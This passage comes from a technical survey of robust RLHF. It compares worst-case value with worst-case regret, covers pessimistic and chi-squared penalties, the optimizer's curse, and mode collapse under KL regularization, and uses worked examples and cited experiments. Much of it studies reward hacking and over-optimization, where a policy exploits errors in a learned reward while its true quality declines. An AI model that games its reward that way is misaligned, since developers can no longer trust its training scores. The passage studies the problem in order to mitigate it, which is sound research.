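in units of the true reward's standard deviation. Here $m$ is the policy's expected rescaled reward, and $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference.

For the four responses, we again use a uniform reference policy and assume that the true reward has the same mean and spread as the learned reward. If the correlation between the two rewards is 0.7, the responses' true rewards in the worst case are about 0.54, 1.14, 0.74 and 0.17. The example policy then averages 0.56, less than the reference policy's 0.65. It is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy only if the correlation exceeds about 0.81, while a policy that splits evenly between the first two responses needs a correlation of only about 0.52.

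In this worst case, unlike the KL adversary's, the neglected second response gets the highest reward while the fourth stays low. The fixed mean forces the adversary to balance its cuts with increases, and the required correlation prevents large increases for low-scoring responses. But the objective still includes only the policy's reward of 0.56, not the additional 0.58 it could have gained by giving the second response.

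Liu and colleagues tested policies trained this way in five environments, including traffic control, a simulated pandemic and RLHF. In the four for which they give their main results, these policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with an earlier method that penalizes distance from the reference policy. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the new method trains directly for this worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen correlations ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring.

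The correlation does not constrain rewards where the reference policy never goes, so the adversary can make them arbitrarily bad there. To keep the worst case realistic, Liu and colleagues also offer a version that requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. This helps if the features are the right ones, but the restricted version lost part of its advantage when the test reward used features that were missing in training.

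Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the adversary's aim instead. They start from a common training method that samples a group of responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get that response's advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

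For each response, they work out the smallest change to the last layer of the reward model that would flip the sign:

$$\text{radius}_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|_2}$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ is the reward model's feature vector for response $j$, and $\bar h$ is the average of these vectors over the group. A separate adversary for each response can change the last layer by up to $\varepsilon$, and the training signal for that response is multiplied by $1 - \varepsilon/\text{radius}_j$. An advantage with a reliable sign keeps nearly its full weight. If a change smaller than $\varepsilon$ would flip the sign, the weight is negative and training pushes that response in the opposite direction.

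Ono and colleagues contrast this with a single adversary for all responses. They show that, for a reward model with a linear last layer, a shared worst case adds one common correction to the update, which doesn't distinguish responses with certain rankings from those with fragile ones.

Their method could also affect neglected outputs. Suppose a group of eight samples contains the first response, which scores 1, seven times and the second response once. The average score is 0.9875, so the second response has a negative advantage, and ordinary training makes it even rarer despite its score of 0.9. If a small change in the reward model would reverse the order of the two scores, the new weighting weakens or reverses this effect. For the example policy, however, only about 15% of groups of eight would contain the second response.

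On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, Ono and colleagues raised the share of summaries that a stronger reward model scored above human-written ones from 21% to 60%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, their method reached 66%, about the same as ordinary training, while a rival method reached 78%. The method also does not replace the KL penalty. When they reduced the penalty's weight to 0.001, quality collapsed with or without the new weighting.

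### The case for regret

Wang and colleagues argue that a policy trained on an imperfect reward should guard against high regret rather than low value, because training chooses among policies. An error that lowers every policy's reward equally can't change which policy is best, yet it lowers worst-case value. Under the cap of 0.25, the adversary uses all its power on a shift that doesn't affect the choice of policy. The argument is especially strong for a learned reward, which has no natural zero.

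This premise is hard to dispute when the only question is how to train the policy. But absolute quality matters when deciding whether to release the model, and a policy can have zero regret on a prompt for which every available answer is bad.

The argument also needs the right standard of comparison. Wang and colleagues use the best single policy for the true reward. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, uses a less demanding standard. Training proceeds in rounds, and in each round the new policy maximizes its worst-case improvement over the policy from the round before:

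$$\max_\pi \; \min_{r} \; \big( J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, r) \big)$$

$J(\pi, r)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and the adversary may choose any reward that explains the collected preferences nearly as well as the best-fitting one. A shift common to all responses also cancels here, so regret isn't needed to avoid that problem.

Jia's standard changes which outputs are exposed. Under this standard and a total budget, the adversary targets the response whose probability has changed most since the previous round. If the previous policy was uniform, that is the first response, and the adversary lowers its reward. If the previous policy gave the second response 95% of the time and the first 5%, the adversary would raise the reward of the second, because the new policy now rarely produces it. The adversary never targets an output that both policies rarely produce.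 This standard suits a developer who mainly wants training to do no harm, while regret suits one who also cares about missed improvements.

The argument also assumes that the learned ranking deserves some trust, an assumption the value penalty doesn't use. Once the budget exceeds 2.2, the value-robust policy gives all four responses equally often, including the one that scores 0.1, while the regret-robust policy still favors the higher-scoring ones. With a budget of 0.11, barely more than the gap between the top two scores, the value-robust policy already splits its probability evenly between those two responses, while the regret-robust policy gives the second one less than 5% of the time.

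Wang and colleagues support the argument with general bounds on how much worse each robust policy can be than the truly best policy. The bound for value robustness counts reward errors on every response that a policy produces often. The bound for regret robustness depends only on differences between policies, so an error on a response that two policies produce equally often cancels out. This can make the regret bound tighter, but not always, because the bound has to cover every policy that would be best under some allowed reward. One of those policies may produce a response that is rare in the data far more often than the truly best policy does.

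### When absolute harm matters

A natural argument for using worst-case value is that a harmful answer is worse than a missed improvement. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a worst-case value explicitly to rule out disastrous performance. It also argues that over a long training run, it is better for a reward model to score answers too low than too high. Under regret, by contrast, the most damaging error is scoring a good answer too low.

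Suppose a cautious answer is worth 0 for certain, and a bold one is worth either 10 or −9, but nobody knows which. Maximizing worst-case value means never giving the bold answer. Minimizing worst-case regret means giving it about 53% of the time, because missing a gain of 10 counts for slightly more than suffering a loss of 9. That seems reasonable if the loss is a slightly annoying reply, but not if it is an injury.

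The least-regret policy becomes more cautious if an injury is scored far below −9, as a defender of regret could argue it should be. At −1,000, the policy gives the bold answer only about 1% of the time. But this works only if the reward scale reflects how bad the outcome is, and a scale fitted to comparisons may not. When people always prefer the harmless answer, we learn that it is better but little about whether the other is bad or catastrophic.

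Worst-case value has an advantage over worst-case regret in cases like the bold answer, where the possible harm lies within the error budget and people would gladly give up a larger benefit to avoid it. It doesn't fix the scale or help with a catastrophic answer that scores near the top. The error on such an answer is far larger than a budget of 0.5, so a guarantee computed with that budget fails under both measures.

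Yan and colleagues train on a weighted average of the ordinary objective and the worst-case one, because they consider the worst case alone too conservative and too dependent on specifying the set of possible rewards exactly. When developers can identify harms in advance, it seems more direct to rule out the harmful answers or penalize them separately, and to use regret to choose among the rest.

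### What a correct ranking implies

Wang and colleagues also give a theorem that favors regret. If the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, though its scores may be off, the regret-robust policy has at least as high a true expected reward as the value-robust policy with the same budget.

The proof compares how much probability each policy gives to the top response, to the top two, and so on down the ranking. The regret-robust policy gives at least as much as the other policy at every step. In the example, it gives the top response 60%, while the other policy gives it 50%, and both give the top two a combined 100%. If the ranking is right, shifting probability to higher-ranked responses can't lower the true expected reward.

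The same reasoning applies to the greedy policy, which always gives the top-scoring response. It has 100% at every step, so it does at least as well as both robust policies whenever the theorem's assumption holds. If the ranking is right, hedging is unnecessary, so the theorem compares how much expected reward the two kinds of hedging lose when neither is needed. With a budget of 0.11 and accurate scores, value robustness loses 0.05 of expected reward and regret robustness loses less than 0.005. The smaller loss is a real advantage, but it doesn't establish that hedging against regret brings any benefit.

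A benefit appears only if the ranking can be wrong. The table gives each policy's true expected reward under four possibilities that a budget of 0.5 allows.

| True rewards | Always the first | Regret-robust | Value-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| First response is worth 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Second response is worth 1.4 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| First response is worth only 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

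The theorem covers the top two rows, where the greedy policy does best. In the bottom two rows, the second response is the best one, and both robust policies do better than the greedy policy. The value-robust policy does slightly better there than the regret-robust policy because it gives the second response more often.

The rows that matter depend on how often the learned ranking is wrong near the top. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the learned reward disagreed with the stronger reward model they used as a judge on about one in seven pairs of responses, so the theorem's assumption didn't hold even there.

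## Where a learned reward can be badly wrong

A disagreement rate of one pair in seven is an average over the responses that someone tested. It doesn't tell us how wrong the learned reward is on any one response, and the error can be much larger on responses that people rarely compared. To account for this, we can weight each error by the data distribution $\mu$ and limit the average:

$$\sum_y \mu(y)\,|r^*(y) - \hat r(y)| \le \varepsilon$$

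If the whole error falls on one response $y$, that response's reward can be wrong by as much as $\varepsilon/\mu(y)$. Many analyses instead limit the average squared error, so that $\sum_y \mu(y)(r^*(y)-\hat r(y))^2 \le \varepsilon^2$. The error on one response can then be at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\mu(y)}$, which grows more slowly as the response gets rarer because squaring makes large errors count for more. The table shows both limits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the first three of the four responses in the running example.

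| Response | Learned reward | Share of the data | Largest error, average limit | Largest error, squared limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.299 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.32 |

A reward scale with fixed ends also limits the error. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the third response can be underrated by at most 0.4 and overrated by at most 0.6. The average limit allows an error of 10, so it doesn't narrow this range at all, but the squared limit of 0.32 still narrows it a little.

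These figures treat each response as a separate unknown. But a reward model generalizes, so comparisons of one answer also inform its score for a rewording of that answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that in the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the data need to cover only the features that a policy's responses use, even if nobody compared those exact responses. So $\mu(y)$ makes most sense as the share of the data that resembles $y$.

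### Coverage and pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose actions using only a fixed record of past ones, as when a hospital has treatment records but can't experiment on patients. Its standard measure of data coverage is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a policy gives a response and how often that response appears in the data:

$$C(\pi) = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

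If the average error over the data is at most $\varepsilon$, the average error over the policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\, C(\pi)$. The coefficient $C(\pi)$ is 1.43 for a policy that always gives the first response and 1,000 for one that always gives the third.

A policy trained only to maximize the learned reward picks whatever scores highest, including a response that scores highest by mistake. To guarantee that it does well, one needs data that cover every policy it might end up with. Pessimism removes most of this requirement. A pessimistic learner subtracts from each policy's expected learned reward the largest error the data allow, $\varepsilon\, C(\pi)$, and picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest result. Write $J(\pi, r)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy one hopes to match. Then

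$$J(\hat\pi, r^*) \;\ge\; J(\hat\pi, \hat r) - \varepsilon\, C(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*, \hat r) - \varepsilon\, C(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*, r^*) - 2\varepsilon\, C(\pi^*)$$

The first and last steps apply the error limit to each policy, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes that expression. The coverage of $\hat\pi$ drops out, so the guarantee depends only on how well the data cover $\pi^*$. Without the subtraction, the result would still include $C(\hat\pi)$, which could be very large.

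The data must cover $\pi^*$ to some extent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that if the coefficient of $\pi^*$ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

One can also apply pessimism to each response separately. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, treat comparisons as links between responses in a network, so a response with few links gets a wide margin of error. Their method subtracts each response's margin from its score before applying the usual KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a margin of 0.5 makes a response about 150 times less likely relative to one with no margin. In a small grid world with uneven data, this raised average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and cut rule violations by 73%. A simplified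 version tested on a language model with half a billion parameters left its accuracy at predicting preferences unchanged at 58%, so the evidence for language models is still limited.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The usual KL penalty also discourages a policy from giving responses that are rare in the data, provided the data came from the reference policy. But the penalty grows slowly as responses get rarer. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand, its KL divergence from the reference policy is only $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, although its average reward error can be a thousand times the average over the data.

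Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \tfrac12 \sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

For the same policy this comes to about 500. The choice of divergence follows from the squared-error limit. When $\mu = \pi_0$, the average error over the policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}}$, so the penalty measures how much of the reward model's accuracy carries over from the data to the new policy.

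Suppose the reference policy matches the data shares above, and the reward model scores the third response at 2.0, though its true reward is 0.6. Because the response is rare, this error adds only 0.0014 to the average error over the data. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy gives the third response 96% of the time, and its true expected reward is about 0.61, down from 0.97 under the reference policy. If we add a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, the best policy gives the third response 0.9% of the time, and its true expected reward is about 0.98.

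A KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ lets the policy multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\lambda}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. With a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, the limit is about $1 + R/\lambda$. For a range of 1 and a weight of 0.1, the limit is roughly 22,000 with the KL penalty and 11 with the chi-squared penalty.

Huang and colleagues build the penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies $r(y) = \lambda \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant, so the policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response. DPO adjusts those probabilities until the implied rewards fit people's choices. Chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO) replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, so a large increase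 in a response's probability requires a much higher reward.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons $\chi$PO needs grows with the coverage coefficient of the policy one hopes to match, whereas the number DPO needs grows with the largest coefficient of any policy it could produce. They measure coverage by the average of $\pi/\pi_0$ over the policy's responses, which is less strict than using the maximum. However, their error bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is already about 22,000 for a reward range $R$ of 5, and the ideal penalty weight depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

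They also compared the two methods on summarization, with these win rates:

| Penalty weight | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard settings in the first row, the difference is within the variation between runs. $\chi$PO's advantage is that it still works when the penalty is too small or training goes on too long, problems that developers can't easily detect.

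The chi-squared penalty also suppresses good responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the example above, if the third response really were worth 2.0, the policy would still give it less than 1% of the time.

### Two guarantees compared

The pessimistic guarantee derived above is the one that Wang and colleagues give for value robustness with a data-weighted budget. For regret robustness they replace the concentrability coefficient with a relative one, which compares two policies:

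$$C_{\text{rel}}(\beta, \pi) = \max_y \frac{|\beta(y) - \pi(y)|}{\mu(y)}$$

The regret-robust policy's true regret is at most $2\varepsilon$ times the largest value of $C_{\text{rel}}(\beta, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the truly best policy and $\beta$ ranges over every policy that would be best under some allowed reward. The proof uses the fact that the regret-robust policy's worst-case regret is no larger than that of $\pi^*$. Under the learned reward, $\pi^*$ can look worse than $\beta$ by at most $\varepsilon\, C_{\text{rel}}(\beta, \pi^*)$, and the adversary can add up to the same amount again.

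Suppose the first response is truly the best and the policy may set its probabilities freely. Then $\pi^*$ always gives the first response, and the value-robust bound is $2 \times 0.01/0.7 \approx 0.029$. For the regret-robust bound, we also have to consider the policy that always gives the third response, because an error of 10 on that response would make it the best. That policy's probability of giving the third response differs from that of $\pi^*$ by 1, and the response has a data share of 0.001, so the bound is $2 \times 0.01 \times 1000 = 20$.

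A loose proof explains only part of this difference. Given these scores and the data-weighted budget, the value-robust policy always gives the first response. The regret-robust policy gives the third response 48% of the time, although it scores 0.4 lower than the first and has almost no comparison data. The third response's true reward could be anywhere from −9.4 to 10.6, so its score of 0.6 is weak evidence of its quality. The regret-robust policy's worst-case regret is about 5, which is below the bound of 20 but still far too high to be useful.

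Fixing the ends of the reward scale helps, but the answer then depends on where the top is. If no response can be worth more than 1.0, always giving the first response has a regret of at most about 0.014. If the scale runs from 0 to 2, the regret-robust policy gives the third response about half the time.

The regret bound improves if policies can't move far from the initial one. Wang and colleagues state their results for a class of policies restricted this way, usually by a limit on the KL divergence. Suppose the initial policy matches the data. To allow a policy that always gives the first response, the KL limit must be at least about 0.36. At that limit, no policy can give the third response more than about 10% of the time, so the regret-robust bound falls from 20 to about 2. Capping the ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ instead lowers the bound much further. The smallest cap that allows $\pi^*$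 is 1.43, which brings the regret-robust bound down to 0.029, the same as the value-robust one.

The regret-robust bound can also be tighter. Suppose the comparisons came from an older model, and the initial policy gives the third response 5% of the time even though it makes up only 0.1% of the data. If every allowed policy gives it between 4.9% and 5.1% of the time, the value-robust bound is at least 0.98, because every policy depends on that response's poorly tested score. But the policies barely differ in how often they give it, so this response alone would make the regret-robust bound only 0.04. Wang and colleagues' argument for relative coverage fits this situation well, but not one where the policy can be chosen freely and some response is nearly absent from the data.

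### Why high scores tend to be too high

Under a data-weighted budget, the regret adversary can treat a rarely tested response as much better than its score. But a response that stands out for its high score is more likely to be worse than that score suggests. When we pick the highest of many noisy scores, we tend to pick one that the noise has raised. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse (Smith and Winkler, 2006).

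*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the effect when a system measures several candidates and keeps the best. With no bias common to all the scores, the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\, m_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. If $h^2$ is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 1, the best of 10 candidates is overrated by about 0.3 and the best of 1,000 by about 0.65, and a language model chooses among far more than 1,000 responses.

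We can use the same reasoning to correct a score. The expected true reward is the average over all candidates plus $h^2$ times the score's difference from that average. A response that people compared less often has a noisier score and a lower $h^2$, so its score should move further toward the average. Suppose the average response to a prompt is worth 0.5, the response the policy produces most often scores 1.0, and one it rarely produces scores 0.9.

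| Reliability $h^2$ of the two scores | Favorite, corrected | Neglected output, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Favorite 0.95, neglected 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.70 |
| Both 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Favorite 0.5, neglected 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

In the top row, the neglected output is much worse than its score suggests, so a policy that hedges toward it will usually do worse. This is the most serious objection to giving rare high scorers more probability. In the bottom row, the favorite is overrated and the neglected output is the better choice. The curse is therefore a reason against hedging when the neglected output is rare in the data, but it can be a reason for hedging when the output is rare only under the policy. Long training makes the second case more common, since it moves the policy away from the responses that people compared.

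Hedging is also unnecessary for anyone who trusts these corrected scores. Splitting probability across outputs makes sense only for someone who doubts the corrections, or who wants protection against the worst case even if it lowers the expected reward.

Inflated scores do harm only when some are more inflated than others, because that can change which output scores highest. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing among treatments after an experiment, points out that regret depends only on which option one picks, however exaggerated its estimate.

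A model with good average accuracy can still be badly wrong about the option it scores highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, yet recommends a treatment whose true outcome is zero. The predicted outcome of that treatment can be close to the best achievable one. Choosing the treatment with the highest prediction selects one where the model's error is large, and such errors had little effect on the average.

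### Evidence of over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated the problem for language models in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized a policy against a smaller model, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and then fell.

Newer experiments show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO, a version of the group-based training described earlier. The model's score from a separate judge peaked at 1.27 above its starting level, then declined. At that peak, the learned reward had risen by 2.80. The judge and the learned reward use different scales, so comparing the two gains doesn't measure inflation, but the later decline clearly shows that the training score had stopped tracking quality. According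 to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way, even though they train no separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and the expected true reward of any other response is simply the average. The most a policy can do is find the best of the tested responses that suit the prompt. Its gain over the initial policy is therefore at most

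$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the initial policy can't help and may do harm.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. For the smallest reward model, the best gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$), although $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). A straight line in $M$ fitted badly (0.571). Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

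If this model is right, a high score on a response unlike anything in the data is no reason to give it more probability. The model assumes that rewards for different responses are independent, which is too strong because real reward models learn something about unseen responses from similar ones. But the assumption is closest to the truth for the most unusual responses, where hedging under a data-weighted budget is strongest.

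Developers can also collect new data as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model during training on the policy's latest responses, using the reward model's own scores to sort them into better and worse. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. The gain is modest, and the method can't do much for outputs the policy rarely produces, because they rarely enter the new data. Asking people to compare those outputs directly would help more. If the third response made up 5% of the data instead of 0.1%, with the same average error, its largest possible error would drop from 10 to 0.2.

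### When to trust the top scores

How much to trust a high score also depends on how many other responses score nearly as high. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies this for methods that sample $N$ responses from the reference policy and use a reward model to pick one, without changing that policy.

The simplest such method, best-of-$N$, takes the response with the highest score. A softer version picks a response with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$. Hsu and colleagues call both optimistic because they rely heavily on small differences among the highest scores. The pessimistic alternative, which corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, uses weights that grow only linearly with the score.

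They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and describe the top of the distribution by a number $\kappa$:

$$P(1 - \hat r \le u) \approx u^{1/\kappa}$$

About 63% of responses score within 0.1 of the maximum when $\kappa$ is 5, but only one in ten billion does when $\kappa$ is 0.1. Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed and the second light-tailed, which is unusual, since a heavy tail normally means that extreme values are rare but very large.

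If many responses score near the maximum, choosing among them can gain little, and the small differences in their scores may be mostly error. Pessimism works better in this case. In Hsu and colleagues' upper bound on regret, the part of the contribution from reward error that depends on how strongly the method favors high scores is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$ for the optimistic rule and $1/(\lambda+1)^2$ for the pessimistic one. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the first is 121 times the second.

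If high scores are rare, a linear rule hardly distinguishes them from the rest, and the optimistic rule gains more. This half of the argument is weaker because it compares approximate upper bounds that hold only when $\kappa$ is much smaller than $\lambda$, so it doesn't cover best-of-$N$, which is the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. When the reference policy supplied the data, the optimizer's curse also inflates rare high scores the most.

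Best-of-Tails estimates $\kappa$ for each prompt from the highest scores in the sample and chooses a rule between the two extremes. Hsu and colleagues tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three language models and four reward models, and on open-ended requests with a fourth language model. As $N$ grew to 1,024, best-of-$N$ typically improved the true reward at first and then reduced it. The linear rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline and reached higher true rewards than the linear rule. The estimate of $\kappa$ is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, and the formula that turns it into a rule is a heuristic.

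Pessimism here has much the same effect as hedging. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, with scores of 1.0 and 0.9. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponential rule produces the second 27% of the time, and the linear rule produces it 48% of the time. But both rules multiply the reference policy's probabilities, so if the reference policy produces the first response 90% of the time and the second 2%, the linear rule leaves the second at about 2% and the exponential rule cuts it to less than 1%.

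## How training makes a model neglect good outputs

Selection rules like these can't recover a response that the reference policy almost never gives. Many neglected outputs, however, were common before reward training, which can almost eliminate a response even if it still scores well. This is an example of mode collapse, in which a trained model concentrates its probability on a few of many acceptable responses.

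Kirk and colleagues documented this loss of variety for RLHF in 2024, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several other studies that found large losses on different linguistic measures. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes later work that traced the loss to DPO. The earlier stage of training, in which the model imitates example answers, preserved variety. After DPO, a model's sampled answers all had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark.

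Something similar happens when a program checks the answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence in its answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy also improved, but not enough to justify the higher confidence, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

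*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, on some datasets, some models vary more than the human text they are supposed to match, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct both too much and too little variety. Training on preferences and rewards, rather than fine-tuning as such, therefore probably causes mode collapse.

### Expected reward gives no reason to spread

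Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so always giving the top-scoring response maximizes it. Moving any probability to a close runner-up lowers expected reward slightly, and nothing in the objective makes up for that.

If two responses tie for the top score, every way of dividing probability between them gives the same expected reward, so an optimal policy may collapse onto one of them but doesn't have to. Ma and colleagues write that without an explicit bonus for randomness, any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response, but their proof shows only that one such optimum exists.

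### What the KL penalty aims for

Adding the KL penalty changes the best policy from a corner of the simplex to a mixture. For one prompt, it is

$$\pi^*_i = \frac{\pi_{0,i}\, e^{\hat r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j \pi_{0,j}\, e^{\hat r_j/\lambda}}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine this optimum by comparing two responses at a time, which removes the sum:

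$$\frac{\pi^*_i}{\pi^*_j} = \frac{\pi_{0,i}}{\pi_{0,j}}\; e^{(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)/\lambda}$$

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the best policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between their probabilities for any $\lambda$. A correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another correct answer before training should still be 15 times rarer afterwards.

When the rewards differ, the factor grows quickly as $\lambda$ shrinks. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.1 at $\lambda = 1$, by 2.7 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and by about 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.01$. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is above $10^{43}$. The table applies this factor to the first two responses of the running example, which score 1.0 and 0.9, for three possible reference policies.

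| Reference odds, first to second | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 1 to 30 | 1 to 27 | 1 to 11 | 730 to 1 |
| 45 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 120 to 1 | 990,000 to 1 |

In the middle row, the reference policy strongly favors the second response, and the two become equally likely at $\lambda = 0.1/\log 30 \approx 0.03$. The policy neglects the first response if the penalty is heavier and the second if it is lighter. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this kind of prediction in a simulation with two good regions, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The formula predicted a switch at a weight of about 0.132, and the trained policy changed which region it favored between 0.15 and 0.10.

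The weight $\lambda$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. On the Bradley–Terry scale, $\lambda = 1$ is a natural baseline. With that weight and a uniform reference policy, the best policy chooses between two answers in the same proportion as people do, so an answer that 60% of people prefer gets 60% of the probability. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, which gives the same answer 98%.

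*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general result of this sort for groups with conflicting preferences and attributes the problem to the KL penalty. It proposes splitting the penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that keeps the policy spread out and one that keeps it near the reference policy. On generated stories, this increased variety with less loss of quality than raising the sampling temperature.

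The penalty's usual weights are far too small for the gaps in reward between good answers. Blaming the penalty itself seems odd, because removing it would leave only the linear objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. It does, but that probability can be as low as one in 22,000.

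### Preference data that favor typical text

A reward model may score two equally good answers differently. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that people tend to prefer the response that a base model gives a higher probability, even when the two are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this bias, because a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly will reproduce it.

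Even a mild preference for typical text can have a large effect. Suppose that the learned reward equals true quality $q$ plus a small bonus for typicality, $\alpha \log \pi_0$. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*_i \;\propto\; \pi_{0,i}^{\,1+\alpha/\lambda}\; e^{q_i/\lambda}$$

Suppose two answers have the same true reward, but the reference policy produces one three times as often as the other. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the ratio grows to 9 to 1 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and to about 177,000 to 1 at $\lambda = 0.01$, where the trained policy almost never produces the rarer answer.

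Typicality bias makes the learned reward underrate good but unusual answers, which is the error that most harms a regret-minimizing policy. The optimizer's curse has the opposite implication, that rare high-scoring answers are usually overrated. The two effects don't generally cancel out. Typicality bias is systematic, so more data of the same kind doesn't remove it, while the optimizer's curse comes from noise and weakens as people compare a response more often.

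Some repetition has a simpler source in the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pattern in generated fiction, built around the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### Is reverse KL to blame?

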